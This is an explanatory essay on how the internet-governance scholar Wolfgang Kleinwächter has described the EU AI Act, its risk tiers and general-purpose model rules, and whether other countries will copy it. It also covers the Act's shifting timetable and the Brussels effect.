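# Wolfgang Kleinwächter on the EU AI Act and European regulatory influence

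## Who is Wolfgang Kleinwächter, and where has he written about the AI Act?

Wolfgang Kleinwächter is a German scholar of internet governance, the study of who runs the internet's shared technical systems and who makes the rules for its use. He is professor emeritus of internet policy and regulation at Aarhus University in Denmark. Since 2022 he has commented, mostly in passing, on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and on whether other countries will follow it.

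He has spent much of his career inside the institutions he writes about. From 2013 to 2015 he sat on the board of ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, a non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses and in which governments advise but do not vote. He also served five years on the committee that nominates part of ICANN's leadership, including one as chair, according to his CircleID author profile, *Wolfgang Kleinwächter*. He was a special ambassador for the NETmundial Initiative, which grew out of a 2014 conference in São Paulo on principles for running the internet. He also belonged to the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an expert group that proposed norms of conduct for states and companies online.

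Kleinwächter refers to two UN institutions in nearly everything he publishes. The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005, partly to agree on how governments and others should share the running of the internet. It was the first UN summit to invite business, civil society, academia and technical experts as official participants, as he recalled in *WSIS+20* (2024). The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is the yearly UN meeting that the summit created. The negotiators in Tunis deliberately gave it no power to make decisions, because they feared that such power would turn it into a battlefield between governments. The UN General Assembly made the IGF permanent in December 2025.

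Multistakeholder governance, the idea that ties these bodies together, means that governments, companies, civil society and technical experts make policy jointly, each in its own role. The phrase "respective roles" comes from the Tunis Agenda, the document that closed the summit in 2005, and Kleinwächter finds the phrase's vagueness useful. States keep their authority over public policy, but no group may act alone or stand in for another. How far outsiders share in a decision depends on the subject. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's protocols, engineers settle standards by "rough consensus", which they gauge by humming instead of voting. Kleinwächter thinks it natural for governments to play the strong part in cybersecurity talks. But he criticizes governments that hold hearings and then decide as they would have anyway, and he distinguishes this "consulting"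 from "sharing".

### The Outlooks and the DENIC reports

His longest-running series is the *Internet Governance Outlook*, an essay published each New Year on CircleID, a website for commentary on internet policy and infrastructure. The first came out on 3 January 2013. Each essay surveys the year's diplomacy on cybersecurity, the digital economy, human rights and technology. Its readers include some of the people he writes about. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, commented under the 2023 edition that he was sharing it with the Leadership Panel of the Internet Governance Forum, which he co-chaired.

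Little of this is about the AI Act. In CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2022* (2022), Kleinwächter gave the European Commission's proposal half a sentence in the part on human rights, and added that China's own AI framework drew partly on it. In CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2023* (2023), he listed it last among several European digital laws and remarked that the White House's "AI Bill of Rights", a set of non-binding principles, read a little differently. He wrote most about the Act in CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2024* (2024), giving it four consecutive paragraphs, about 300 words, in a chapter that also covers the UN, the British AI summit at Bletchley Park and autonomous weapons. His AI chapter in CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2025* covers coming summits, military AI and a debate in the UN Security Council, but not the AI Act, which had entered into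 force the previous August.

CircleID has also published his reports from the IGF meetings in Kyoto (2023) and Riyadh (2024) and a 2026 essay on how AI governance differs from internet governance. CircleID's introductions to these pieces emphasize UN processes, and none mentions the Act by name.

Kleinwächter also writes regularly for DENIC, the registry that runs Germany's .de domain. His monthly and quarterly reports for its blog cover events in internet governance, and AI regulation is a frequent heading. It was one of four main topics in DENIC's *Q3/2023* (2023). He mentions the Act less often than one would expect from a German observer writing for a German company. His summary for DENIC's *Monthly Report 01/2024* (2024) covered the AI sessions at the World Economic Forum in Davos and Belgium's plans for reorganising EU digital policy, but did not mention the Act. The European Parliament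 approved the law on 13 March 2024. His summary for DENIC's *Monthly Report 03/2024* (2024) left out the vote and mentioned the Act only to explain that a new AI treaty from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, supplements it.

He wrote more about the Act in DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026). Most of that report concerns AI, and he mentions the Act four times, once to credit the EU with having "pioneered the field".

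The DENIC reports are mainly digests of events, and much of the opinion in them belongs to other people. In *Monthly Report 05/2023* (2023), for instance, Kleinwächter quoted a statement that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, sets a "gold standard", but the quotation is no evidence of what he thinks. He made the remark about pioneering in his own voice without citing a source, so it counts as his judgement, though a slight one. The Outlooks can combine quotations with his own opinions. In the 2024 edition on CircleID, he quoted the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, on the Act's contribution to global rules, and then added a short sentence expressing his own doubt.

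### The Act from proposal to December 2026

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the Act in April 2021, taking a risk-based approach with stricter duties for riskier uses of AI. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, and the European Parliament then added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. The two institutions reached a political agreement in December 2023 and formally adopted the text in the spring of 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Kleinwächter wrote in January 2024 that the Act "was completed successfully in December 2023", referring to the political agreement. In the same sentence he presented President Biden's executive order on AI as a response to the Act, but Biden signed the order in October 2023, so he can only have been responding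 to a draft.

Different parts of the Act apply from different dates. In 2026 the EU changed several of these dates through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, a Commission package to simplify EU digital laws. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. In its preamble, lawmakers explained that the technical standards for high-risk AI systems, the national authorities and the assessment procedures were all late, so companies faced a heavier burden than expected. A company that follows the standards is legally presumed to comply with the Act. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, according to the updated edition of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

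The current dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The earlier date for high-risk AI in regulated products appears in the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank.

| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions, AI literacy, first set of bans | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
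| Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Transparency duties for chatbots, deepfakes and other AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | unchanged, but generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
| Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | none (new) | 2 December 2026 |
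| At least one regulatory sandbox (a supervised test scheme) in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk AI in listed fields such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Enforcement is also recent. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models only on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began, as the European Commission explained in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). National authorities police most other AI systems. The newest prohibition, which the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), had applied for three days on 5 December.

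The European Union changed some of the Act's content as well as its timetable. Companies must now take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, rather than ensure a sufficient level of it as the Act originally required. Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", one of the tests for whether an AI system counts as high-risk, to exclude functions that serve only convenience, efficiency or user assistance.

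This timetable limits what anyone can say about the Act's influence abroad. Foreign parliaments have been able to copy the text since it was published, but the high-risk rules are not yet in operation, and no company has had to redesign a product by law to comply with them.

### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. The effect works through two channels.

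One channel is company practice. A firm that sells in Europe has to follow European rules there, and the market is usually too large to give up. If running one product for Europe and another for everyone else costs more than a single strict version, the firm will apply the European rule worldwide, even if no foreign government acts. The other channel is legislation. States outside the EU write European rules into their own law because they admire them, want easier trade with Europe, or would rather not draft from scratch.

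The GDPR, which the EU adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018, is the standard example of both channels. Microsoft announced that month that it would extend the GDPR's main rights, such as the right to see and delete one's data, to its consumer customers worldwide. In August 2018 Brazil enacted a general data protection law that closely follows the European model. Evidence for one channel is weak evidence for the other, though, because companies may adopt a European rule everywhere while other legislatures ignore it, and a country may copy a statute whose requirements firms had until then met only in Europe.

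Kleinwächter writes about how EU law influences legislation in other countries. In the 2023 Outlook on CircleID, he explained the Brussels effect by saying that many countries copy language from EU directives and adjust it to their own circumstances, a practice he said began with the GDPR. The year before, also on CircleID, he had called the GDPR a global standard that China, the United States and many other countries used as a blueprint for their privacy rules. This is fair for China, whose Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 has a good deal in common with the GDPR, but too strong for the United States. Congress had passed no general privacy law when he wrote, and any borrowing had happened in individual states, California first among them.

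He also calls the GDPR a directive, but it is a regulation. Each member state has to turn a directive into its own national law, whereas a regulation such as the GDPR or the AI Act binds people and companies directly. The mistake does little damage to his point about copying, but it suggests that these passages are better read as political commentary than as a guide to the law. His explanation of the Brussels effect there leaves out company practice, so it is relevant to what other legislatures do but is little help in predicting what AI developers will do with their products.

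## How does he describe the Act's risk-based approach and its rules for general-purpose AI?

In his 2022 Outlook on CircleID, Kleinwächter discussed the Commission's AI proposal in the part on human rights because he thought AI raised the fundamental issue of "human dignity". He discussed two other EU proposals, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, in a separate part on the digital economy.

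Kleinwächter compared the proposal with two other texts. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021, with support from China and Russia. It rejects the use of AI for mass surveillance and for social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour, but is not binding. The Council of Europe had started to draft its own legal framework. He pointed out that the EU and the Council of Europe were now both working on binding law.

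This grouping fits the Act's aims better than its legal design. Protecting fundamental rights is one of the Act's stated purposes, but the Commission modelled the rules for high-risk AI on EU product-safety law. A company that develops a high-risk AI system or sells one under its own name (a "provider") has to manage the system's risks, document how it works and attach a CE mark before putting it on the market, much as a toy manufacturer does. The Act offers comparatively little direct help to people harmed by an AI system. They can complain to a supervisory authority and, for some high-risk decisions, demand an explanation.

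### The four risk categories

Kleinwächter summarised the risk-based approach most fully in DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to July 2024* (2024), where he sorted AI applications into four categories. The Commission also uses four categories to explain the Act, although the Act does not number them.

| Risk | Example | What the Act requires | Kleinwächter's summary |
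|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring that leads to unjustified disadvantage | Nobody may sell or use it | A general ban on applications that "violate human dignity" |
| High | Software that ranks job applicants | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and an assessment before sale | Strict supervision, for example in medicine, courts and personnel administration |
| Limited | A customer-service chatbot | The provider must make sure that users know they are dealing with AI | A "graduated supervisory regime" |
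| Minimal | A spam filter | No duties specific to this category | No requirements |

His summary is serviceable, but the first row could mislead. He also defined the bans by human dignity in the 2024 Outlook, but the Act lists particular practices and contains no such general test. The banned practices include behavioural manipulation, the untargeted scraping of facial images and some kinds of predictive policing, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital legislation. Several bans have exceptions. For instance, police may use live facial recognition in public to look for a kidnapping victim if national law allows it and a court or independent authority approves. Concern for dignity helps explain why lawmakers chose these bans, but a company cannot use it to work out whether its product is legal.

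In the third row he overstates the law's demands, since the main duty for limited-risk systems is disclosure. He described this part better two years later in DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026), where he listed the disclosure duties for chatbots, deepfakes and AI-generated content. As for the fourth row, the Act's AI literacy provision applies to companies whatever the risk of the systems they provide or use.

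The categories depend mainly on what a system is for. A company could use the same language model to filter spam, answer customers or screen job applicants, with different duties for each use. A system is not high-risk just because it is used in a sensitive field. AI in a medical device, for example, is high-risk only if it is the device itself or a safety component of it, and medical-device law already requires an outside body to check that device.

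### Certification and other unfinished work

In his January 2024 Outlook on CircleID, Kleinwächter called the Act much more complex than the GDPR and "not yet complete". Both claims were correct. The GDPR has 99 articles and no annexes, while the Act as adopted has 113 articles and 13 annexes and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. He listed four remaining tasks: codes of conduct, powers for national supervisors, certification, and a European office for AI.

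He was wrong to write that AI applications "have to be certified according to the four risk categories". Banned systems cannot be certified, and limited-risk and minimal-risk systems need no certificate. Only high-risk systems go through what the Act calls a conformity assessment, and in most of the listed fields, including employment, education and credit, the provider does it alone. The provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act, then signs a declaration that the system complies. An independent assessor must assess some biometric systems, mainly where the provider has not fully applied recognised standards, and products that already needed outside assessment, such as many medical devices.

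The Act relies far more on companies assessing themselves, with public authorities checking afterwards, than Kleinwächter's description suggests. Taken literally, his description would fit something like a licensing system for all AI.

The Commission created the AI Office by a decision in the same month that Kleinwächter published his list, and he later reported that it had five units and would employ more than 100 people. National supervision took longer to set up. Member states had until August 2025 to name their authorities, but Germany's implementing law, which designates the Federal Network Agency, took effect only on 29 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act for the implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Regulation entered into force* (2026). In DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment in November 2025* (2025), Kleinwächter only briefly mentioned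 the Commission's proposal to delay the AI rules. He wrote more about the savings the Commission expected and about critics who accused it of bowing to American technology companies.

He also misjudged how the supervisors relate to each other. In the July–August 2026 report for DENIC, he wrote that national authorities support the AI Office, and he called the AI Board, which represents the member states, the highest governing body. But national authorities also supervise most AI systems themselves. The Board advises and coordinates, but it cannot overrule the Office or the national authorities.

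### The comparison with Biden's executive order

Kleinwächter wrote on CircleID that everybody agreed by 2024 that AI needed some regulation, "but the bad news is that nobody knows how to do it." The proposals he described ranged from detailed rules, with defined duties and some outright bans, to framework rules, which state general principles and leave the details until the effects of particular applications are clearer. He did not say which he preferred.

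He considered EU regulation more detailed, with "specific regulations for various applications", and US regulation more general, with a "framework approach". The Trade and Technology Council, a forum for EU-US talks, had not resolved this difference. The Council of Europe's AI treaty is also more general. In his March 2024 report for DENIC, he noted that this made it easier for states outside the EU to accept.

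The contrast with the United States is only partly right. The EU wrote one law for nearly all sectors, excluding military AI, with duties that vary by use, rather than separate regulations for separate applications. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was in some ways more piecemeal, since Biden told federal departments to work out guidance for their own fields, including health, housing and employment.

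Kleinwächter described Biden's executive order as legally binding, though not a formal law. It bound federal agencies and affected most companies only indirectly, but Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. The order set the reporting threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training. The AI Act also uses training computation to decide which models face its strictest model rules, but sets the threshold at 10^25. Kleinwächter mentioned "a lot of similarities" between the two texts but did not name this one, which is among the closest.

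His claim that the Act prompted the order is also doubtful. On 29 November 2023, a month after Biden signed the order, Kohn and van Neerven (2023) wrote in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* that negotiators were still arguing over the rules for general-purpose AI. Biden may well have wanted to keep up with Brussels, but the order also built on voluntary safety commitments that the White House had obtained from leading AI companies that summer.

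The comparison went out of date in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In the second quarter of 2026, Kleinwächter told DENIC's readers that the EU had set standards with its Act while the Trump administration rejected AI regulation. But he saw more nuanced American positions emerging after Trump issued an executive order on AI in June 2026.

### General-purpose models

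Kleinwächter's account of the EU approach fits general-purpose models least well, because such a model has no single application. The Commission wrote its proposal before the first generative AI tools reached the public and included no specific requirements for them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act*. The rules that Parliament and the Council added nearly caused the law to fail. Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming* reports that Germany, France and Italy came out against Parliament's strict version on 10 November 2023. Kohn and van Neerven attributed the resistance to a wish to spare domestic AI companies. The negotiators settled on two tiers, with basic duties for every general-purpose model and stricter ones for the most capable.

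Under the basic tier, a provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

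Systemic risk, in the Act, means a risk from the most advanced capabilities that could do large-scale harm, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights, and that can spread through the many products built on a model. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Four further duties follow:

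- testing the model, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assessing and reducing systemic risks;
- reporting serious incidents;
- protecting the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* discusses whether these rules still count as a risk-based approach, a question that was open as soon as the deal was done. The upper tier depends on risk, but it is defined by what a model can do and how far its effects may reach, whereas the four risk categories are defined mostly by uses. A developer can therefore have duties under the Act before anyone has decided what the model is for.

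None of this appears in Kleinwächter's two main descriptions of the Act, the 2024 Outlook and the DENIC report of that summer. The omission is surprising, since the model rules had been the main obstacle in the last weeks of negotiation and his own government was among the objectors. It can be easy to miss because he uses the abbreviation "GPAI" for two different things. In the 2022 Outlook and his DENIC report for April to June 2026, it stands for the Global Partnership on AI, an international body. In the July–August 2026 report, it stands for general-purpose AI models, which he mentions as a particular responsibility of the AI Office.

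### The code of practice

The Act sets goals for model providers but gives little detail on how to meet them, so it provides for a code of practice to supply that detail. Kleinwächter may have included this code in his list of unfinished work, where he wrote that "Codes of Conduct" would be developed with business, science and civil society, which is close to how the code was developed. But the Act uses "codes of conduct" to mean voluntary commitments for AI systems that are not high-risk, and it is unclear from his sentence which he meant.

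The AI Office opened the drafting on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, including model providers, other companies, academics and civil society groups. Thirteen independent experts led the working groups and wrote the text. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, missed the Act's deadline of 2 May, and delivered the final version on 10 July. Civil society groups complained during the process that the large developers had better access to the drafters than they did.

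The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models. They include a standard form for documenting a model and a commitment not to get around paywalls when collecting training data. The much longer safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Its signatories promise to examine four dangers in every case: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and send the AI Office a report on each model before releasing it.

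Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show by other means that they meet their duties under the Act. By the start of August 2025, about two dozen companies had signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

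Kleinwächter gave the code one sentence, in a paragraph on the EU's quantum strategy in DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment in July and August 2025* (2025). He reported that the Commission had adopted the final version, "a guideline for the application of its AI law". In fact, the Commission received the text from the experts on that date and endorsed it on 1 August. It issued its guidelines on general-purpose models separately. His longer report on the same months, DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment from July to September 2025* (2025), has a detailed part on AI. That part covers the new UN bodies and the American and Chinese action plans, but not the code or the Act. The code he mentioned in DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment in Dezember 2025* is a different one, on labelling AI-generated content.

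Kleinwächter gives no opinion of the code or the model rules in these passages, so it would be wrong to cite him for or against either. Even his report on the start of enforcement is mostly a list of dates and institutions. Its heading's claim that the Act "Fully Enters Into Force" overstates what happened in August 2026. TechGDPR's *Data protection digest 1 Aug 2026* (2026) more exactly described the Act as becoming applicable "with high-risk AI temporarily excluded".

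## Does he expect other countries to follow Europe's AI rules?

Kleinwächter doubts that other countries will follow Europe's digital rules as readily as they followed the GDPR. He left the question open from 2022 to 2024 and has been sceptical since 2025. His later statements are about EU digital law in general and mention the AI Act as one law among many, so they are limited evidence of what he expects for the Act itself.

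### From global standard to "lost its attraction"

In the 2022 Outlook on CircleID, Kleinwächter wondered whether the EU's planned laws on digital markets and online platforms would spread as the GDPR had. He thought the EU's AI proposal had already influenced China, whose AI framework of September 2021 he described as "partly inspired by" it.

He neither named the Chinese document nor gave evidence. He probably meant the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding code that a committee under China's science ministry issued that month. Its principles for developers include fairness, privacy, human control and accountability. The European proposal was five months old, so the drafters may well have read it and could have been inspired by it, but the text shows little sign of this. The code has no list of high-risk uses and no conformity assessment, and it builds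 on Chinese principles from June 2019, nearly two years before the Commission's proposal.

His other claim from 2022, that the United States used the GDPR as a blueprint, is hard to reconcile with what he reported a year later. In the 2023 Outlook on CircleID, he called it "remarkable" that Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's cyber ambassador, had referred to the Cross-Border Privacy Rules and not the GDPR when he spoke about global privacy protection at the IGF in December 2022. Those rules are a voluntary certification scheme from the Asia-Pacific forum APEC. Even California's privacy law generally lets companies collect and sell adults' data until they object, whereas the GDPR requires a company to have a legal ground, such as consent, before it starts.

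In the same 2023 essay, he asked whether the EU was strong enough to convince the United States to follow it. He thought a transatlantic consensus would have a tremendous effect on internet regulation everywhere. He already saw American agreement as important to Europe's success, which helps explain why President Trump matters so much in his later essays.

At the turn of 2024 he was still undecided. In DENIC's *Q4/2023*, he quoted without comment von der Leyen's prediction that the Act would contribute significantly to global rules. In the 2024 Outlook on CircleID, he added that she hoped for a second Brussels effect, but wrote that "this remains to be seen." His next paragraph begins by saying the Act is more complex than the GDPR, which reads like his reason for doubt, though he doesn't explicitly connect the two. The hope for a Brussels effect is his interpretation of her words, since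 a law can contribute to global rules without other countries copying it.

A year later, in the 2025 Outlook on CircleID, he concluded that the Brussels effect "has lost its attraction" because the EU's digital rulebook had grown to thousands of pages that are hard to understand and implement. In CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2026*, he wrote that the effect "will not work anymore as in the past", which leaves room for some influence. He has continued to credit the EU with pioneering AI regulation, but that doesn't mean he expects many countries to follow it.

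### Complexity and missing competitors

Complexity is his oldest reason, and it can at least explain a change, since the EU added most of these laws after the GDPR. But a foreign parliament can copy one law, or one idea from a law, without adopting the whole rulebook. South Korea's AI law has 43 articles to the Act's 113, but like the Act, it sets stricter duties for riskier uses of AI.

The argument is stronger when applied to the institutions behind the Act. To run a similar system, a country needs technical standards, independent assessors and authorities that can inspect products. The EU had decades of experience with all three from product-safety law, yet its standards for the Act still came late. A smaller country could copy the Act's text in a few months but have nobody to enforce it.

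Kleinwächter also pointed out in 2025 that the EU has a large rulebook but no companies that can compete with the American and Chinese technology giants. This was equally true in 2018, when the GDPR began to spread, so it can't explain why the Brussels effect has weakened since. Europe's influence over companies depends on what Europeans buy. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025) lists the EU being the world's largest importer of digital services among the main drivers of the effect. A shortage of European suppliers might even increase those imports.

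Europe's shortage of successful AI companies could matter more to foreign governments. A country that wants its own AI industry may blame the rules for that shortage. Whether or not it is correct, that belief would make the Act harder to promote as a model.

### Threats from Washington

Both reasons predate Trump's return to office. In 2026 Kleinwächter added that Trump had fundamentally challenged the EU's role as a digital rule-maker and would "fire back" if the EU kept punishing American companies.

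The dispute between the United States and the EU over digital rules had been building for a year. Kleinwächter recalled in DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment January to March 2026* that Vice-President Vance criticised the AI Act at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and refused to sign the joint declaration. By April, Voelsen (2025) was describing American technology policy as explicitly directed against European digital policy in *Technologiepolitik unter Trump II*. The Commission still fined Apple, Meta, Google and X that year. Chmura (2025) argued in *Digital Sovereignty as De Facto Tariff?* that the fines fell so heavily on American platforms that they increasingly resembled a tariff. In December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner and a leading advocate of the EU's platform rules, from entering the United States.

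This dispute centres on measures other than the AI Act. The Commission imposed those fines under competition law, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, and Kleinwächter calls the last two the main contested laws. The threat he reported in DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment in June 2026* concerned digital taxes. Trump said he would raise tariffs by 100 per cent on European countries that favour such a tax. These taxes are national measures, and Britain, one of the three countries Kleinwächter listed, is not in the EU.

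American pressure could still discourage countries that might otherwise copy the Act, especially those that depend on trade with the United States. In June 2025 Canada agreed to drop its digital services tax two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A government considering an AI law that would burden American companies has reason to fear similar pressure. Such threats have less effect on the companies' duties in Europe. Google and OpenAI must follow the Act there despite Trump's objections, and both signed the EU's code of practice in 2025.

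### The Digital Omnibus as a concession

In spring 2025 the EU insisted that it would not dilute its digital rules to get a trade deal, according to CircleID's *How Trump’s Trade War Is Reshaping the Global Internet*. Kleinwächter saw the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed that November, as "a signal to the Trump Administration". He wrote in January 2026 that it had "reduced some regulatory burdens", but it was still a proposal then. The AI part did not appear in the EU's Official Journal until 24 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

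Besides the pressure from Washington, lawmakers had a practical reason for delay because the technical standards were late, and some member states wanted lighter rules for their own companies. In 2025, Germany's digital ministry was already talking to the Commission about avoiding overregulation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #84*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told the Munich Security Conference in February 2026 that the Omnibus did not mean deregulation.

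Observers disagree about how much the EU has conceded. Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* warns that the narrowing of the rules risks damaging the EU's reputation, and recommends that the EU admit the Act's "limited exportability". A contributor to Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), who considers the Act overregulation, found the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thought Brussels had merely gained time. If the second view is right, foreign lawmakers can still copy much the same law. But they have good reason to wait, because they won't be able to see how its main high-risk rules work in practice until at least December 2027.

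### More digital empires, and the Chinese exception

For his last reason, Kleinwächter takes issue with Anu Bradford's 2023 book *Digital Empires*. Bradford described three competing models: a market-led American one, a state-led Chinese one and a rights-based European one. Governments fight each other over these models and also fight technology companies. The two kinds of conflict merge when Trump threatens the EU over a fine on Apple.

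In 2025 Kleinwächter added India, Brazil, Russia, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to the list of empires. A year later he left out Russia and added Indonesia and the African Union. He uses the word "empire" more loosely than Bradford, who means a power that exports its way of regulating. Most of the newcomers want control over their own digital economies, and it's not obvious that they have a model to export.

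Countries with such ambitions add to the competition the EU faces, but they can still borrow from its rules. Brazil is on both of his lists, and its AI bill takes a good deal from the EU. Brazil also joined the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China founded in July 2026 with 29 signatories and which had 38 members by the end of August, according to Kleinwächter's July–August report for DENIC. Brazil can cooperate with China on AI infrastructure and borrow from the EU when it drafts legislation.

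China is the exception to his pessimism. He wrote in 2026 that it is "still using European approaches to regulate the digital space" but ignores the human rights safeguards. His description fits data protection fairly well, since China's privacy law resembles the GDPR but leaves the state wide powers of surveillance.

The claim is weaker for AI. China regulated one technology at a time, and its binding rules for recommendation algorithms (March 2022), deepfakes (January 2023) and public generative AI services (August 2023) all took effect before the EU adopted the Act. China required labels on deepfakes more than three years before the EU did. Its generative AI rules also require providers to uphold "core socialist values", which did not come from the EU.

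His point about missing safeguards is more interesting than the claim that other countries borrow from the Act. In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) expected the Act to spread, but argued that its spread could undermine the EU's aims. The Act's product-safety method gives only limited protection to fundamental rights, so a government could adopt its testing, documentation and labelling rules without adopting European values. If Almada and Radu are right, counting the countries that copy the Act will overstate the EU's success.

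### One product through both channels

Most of Kleinwächter's reasons concern governments, but the Act could also spread through companies. For example, an American company that sells software for ranking job applicants will have to meet the Act's high-risk duties from December 2027 to sell that software in the EU. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* lists this direct legal reach first among four "Brussels effects". At this stage, the company has changed nothing for its customers elsewhere.

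A company might apply only part of the Act outside Europe. If it retrains its model on better data to satisfy the Act, it will probably sell the improved model everywhere, because maintaining two is expensive. It has no such reason to register the product in an EU database for a customer in Texas, or to give that customer the European instructions on human oversight.

Two forecasts from 2022 differ on how common this will be. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) thought it particularly likely at large American technology companies with high-risk systems. In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, Alex Engler more cautiously expected the Act to change some international markets without setting a comprehensive world standard. A hiring tool built into an international platform is hard to divide by country, but a company can easily separate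 software made for local clients. Engler based his forecast on the law's design, long before Trump's threats or the Omnibus.

The company could also stay out of Europe. The Centre for European Reform noted in January 2025 that technology firms were increasingly withholding new services from Europeans and blaming EU laws. The complexity of those laws may well encourage this, and if so, Kleinwächter's first reason would apply to companies too.

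Suppose the same company sells its software in Seoul. South Korea's law covers AI used in hiring, so the company has duties there whatever it decided about its global product, and it would keep them even if the EU repealed the Act. Without a Korean law, customers there might still have received the retrained model. Kleinwächter could therefore be right that governments have lost interest in European law but wrong about its influence on products.

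The case that the Brussels Effect is reviving is mainly about companies. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article by an outside contributor, disputes the fashionable dismissal of Europe's power over technology markets. It notes that the GDPR reached companies wherever they were based and carried penalties large enough to worry their boards. The AI Act likewise covers foreign providers that sell in the EU, with fines of up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for banned practices and 3 per cent for most other breaches. This gives companies a strong incentive to comply in Europe, but whether they apply the same rules elsewhere still depends on the cost of keeping two versions of a product.

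### Who has copied the Act?

So far the legislative record mostly supports Kleinwächter. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the think tank Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), found that few countries had imitated the EU's AI rules. Peru stood out, with seventeen bills and two AI laws that echo the European model, though analysts doubted that it had the means to enforce the laws. Otherwise only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. The table also lists South Korea and three American states.

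| Place | What happened | Resemblance to the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024; in force since 22 January 2026 | Extra duties for "high-impact" AI and labels for generated content, but no list of banned practices |
| Brazil | The Senate passed a bill in December 2024; the Chamber of Deputies ended 2025 without a vote | Bans and high-risk uses, with broader rights for affected people |
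| Canada | The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died in January 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament suspended | Duties for "high-impact" systems |
| Colorado | Passed a law in May 2024; in August 2025 postponed its start to 30 June 2026 | Duties for "high-risk" systems in fields such as employment and lending, aimed at discrimination |
| Virginia | The legislature passed a bill on high-risk AI; the governor vetoed it in March 2025 | Similar to Colorado's |
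| Texas | Lawmakers gave up a broad high-risk bill and passed a narrower law in 2025 | Some prohibited uses, but no general system for high-risk AI |

South Korea is the best evidence against Kleinwächter's pessimism, since it passed a general AI law about half a year after the EU. But its law is much milder, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly 20,000 dollars), and the government promised companies at least a year without fines. Canada, one of the two countries CEPA named as having a similar draft, no longer has a bill.

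In 2025, California and New York passed laws requiring developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These laws resemble the EU's rules for general-purpose models more than its four risk categories. However, both states use the computing threshold from Biden's executive order instead of the EU's lower one.

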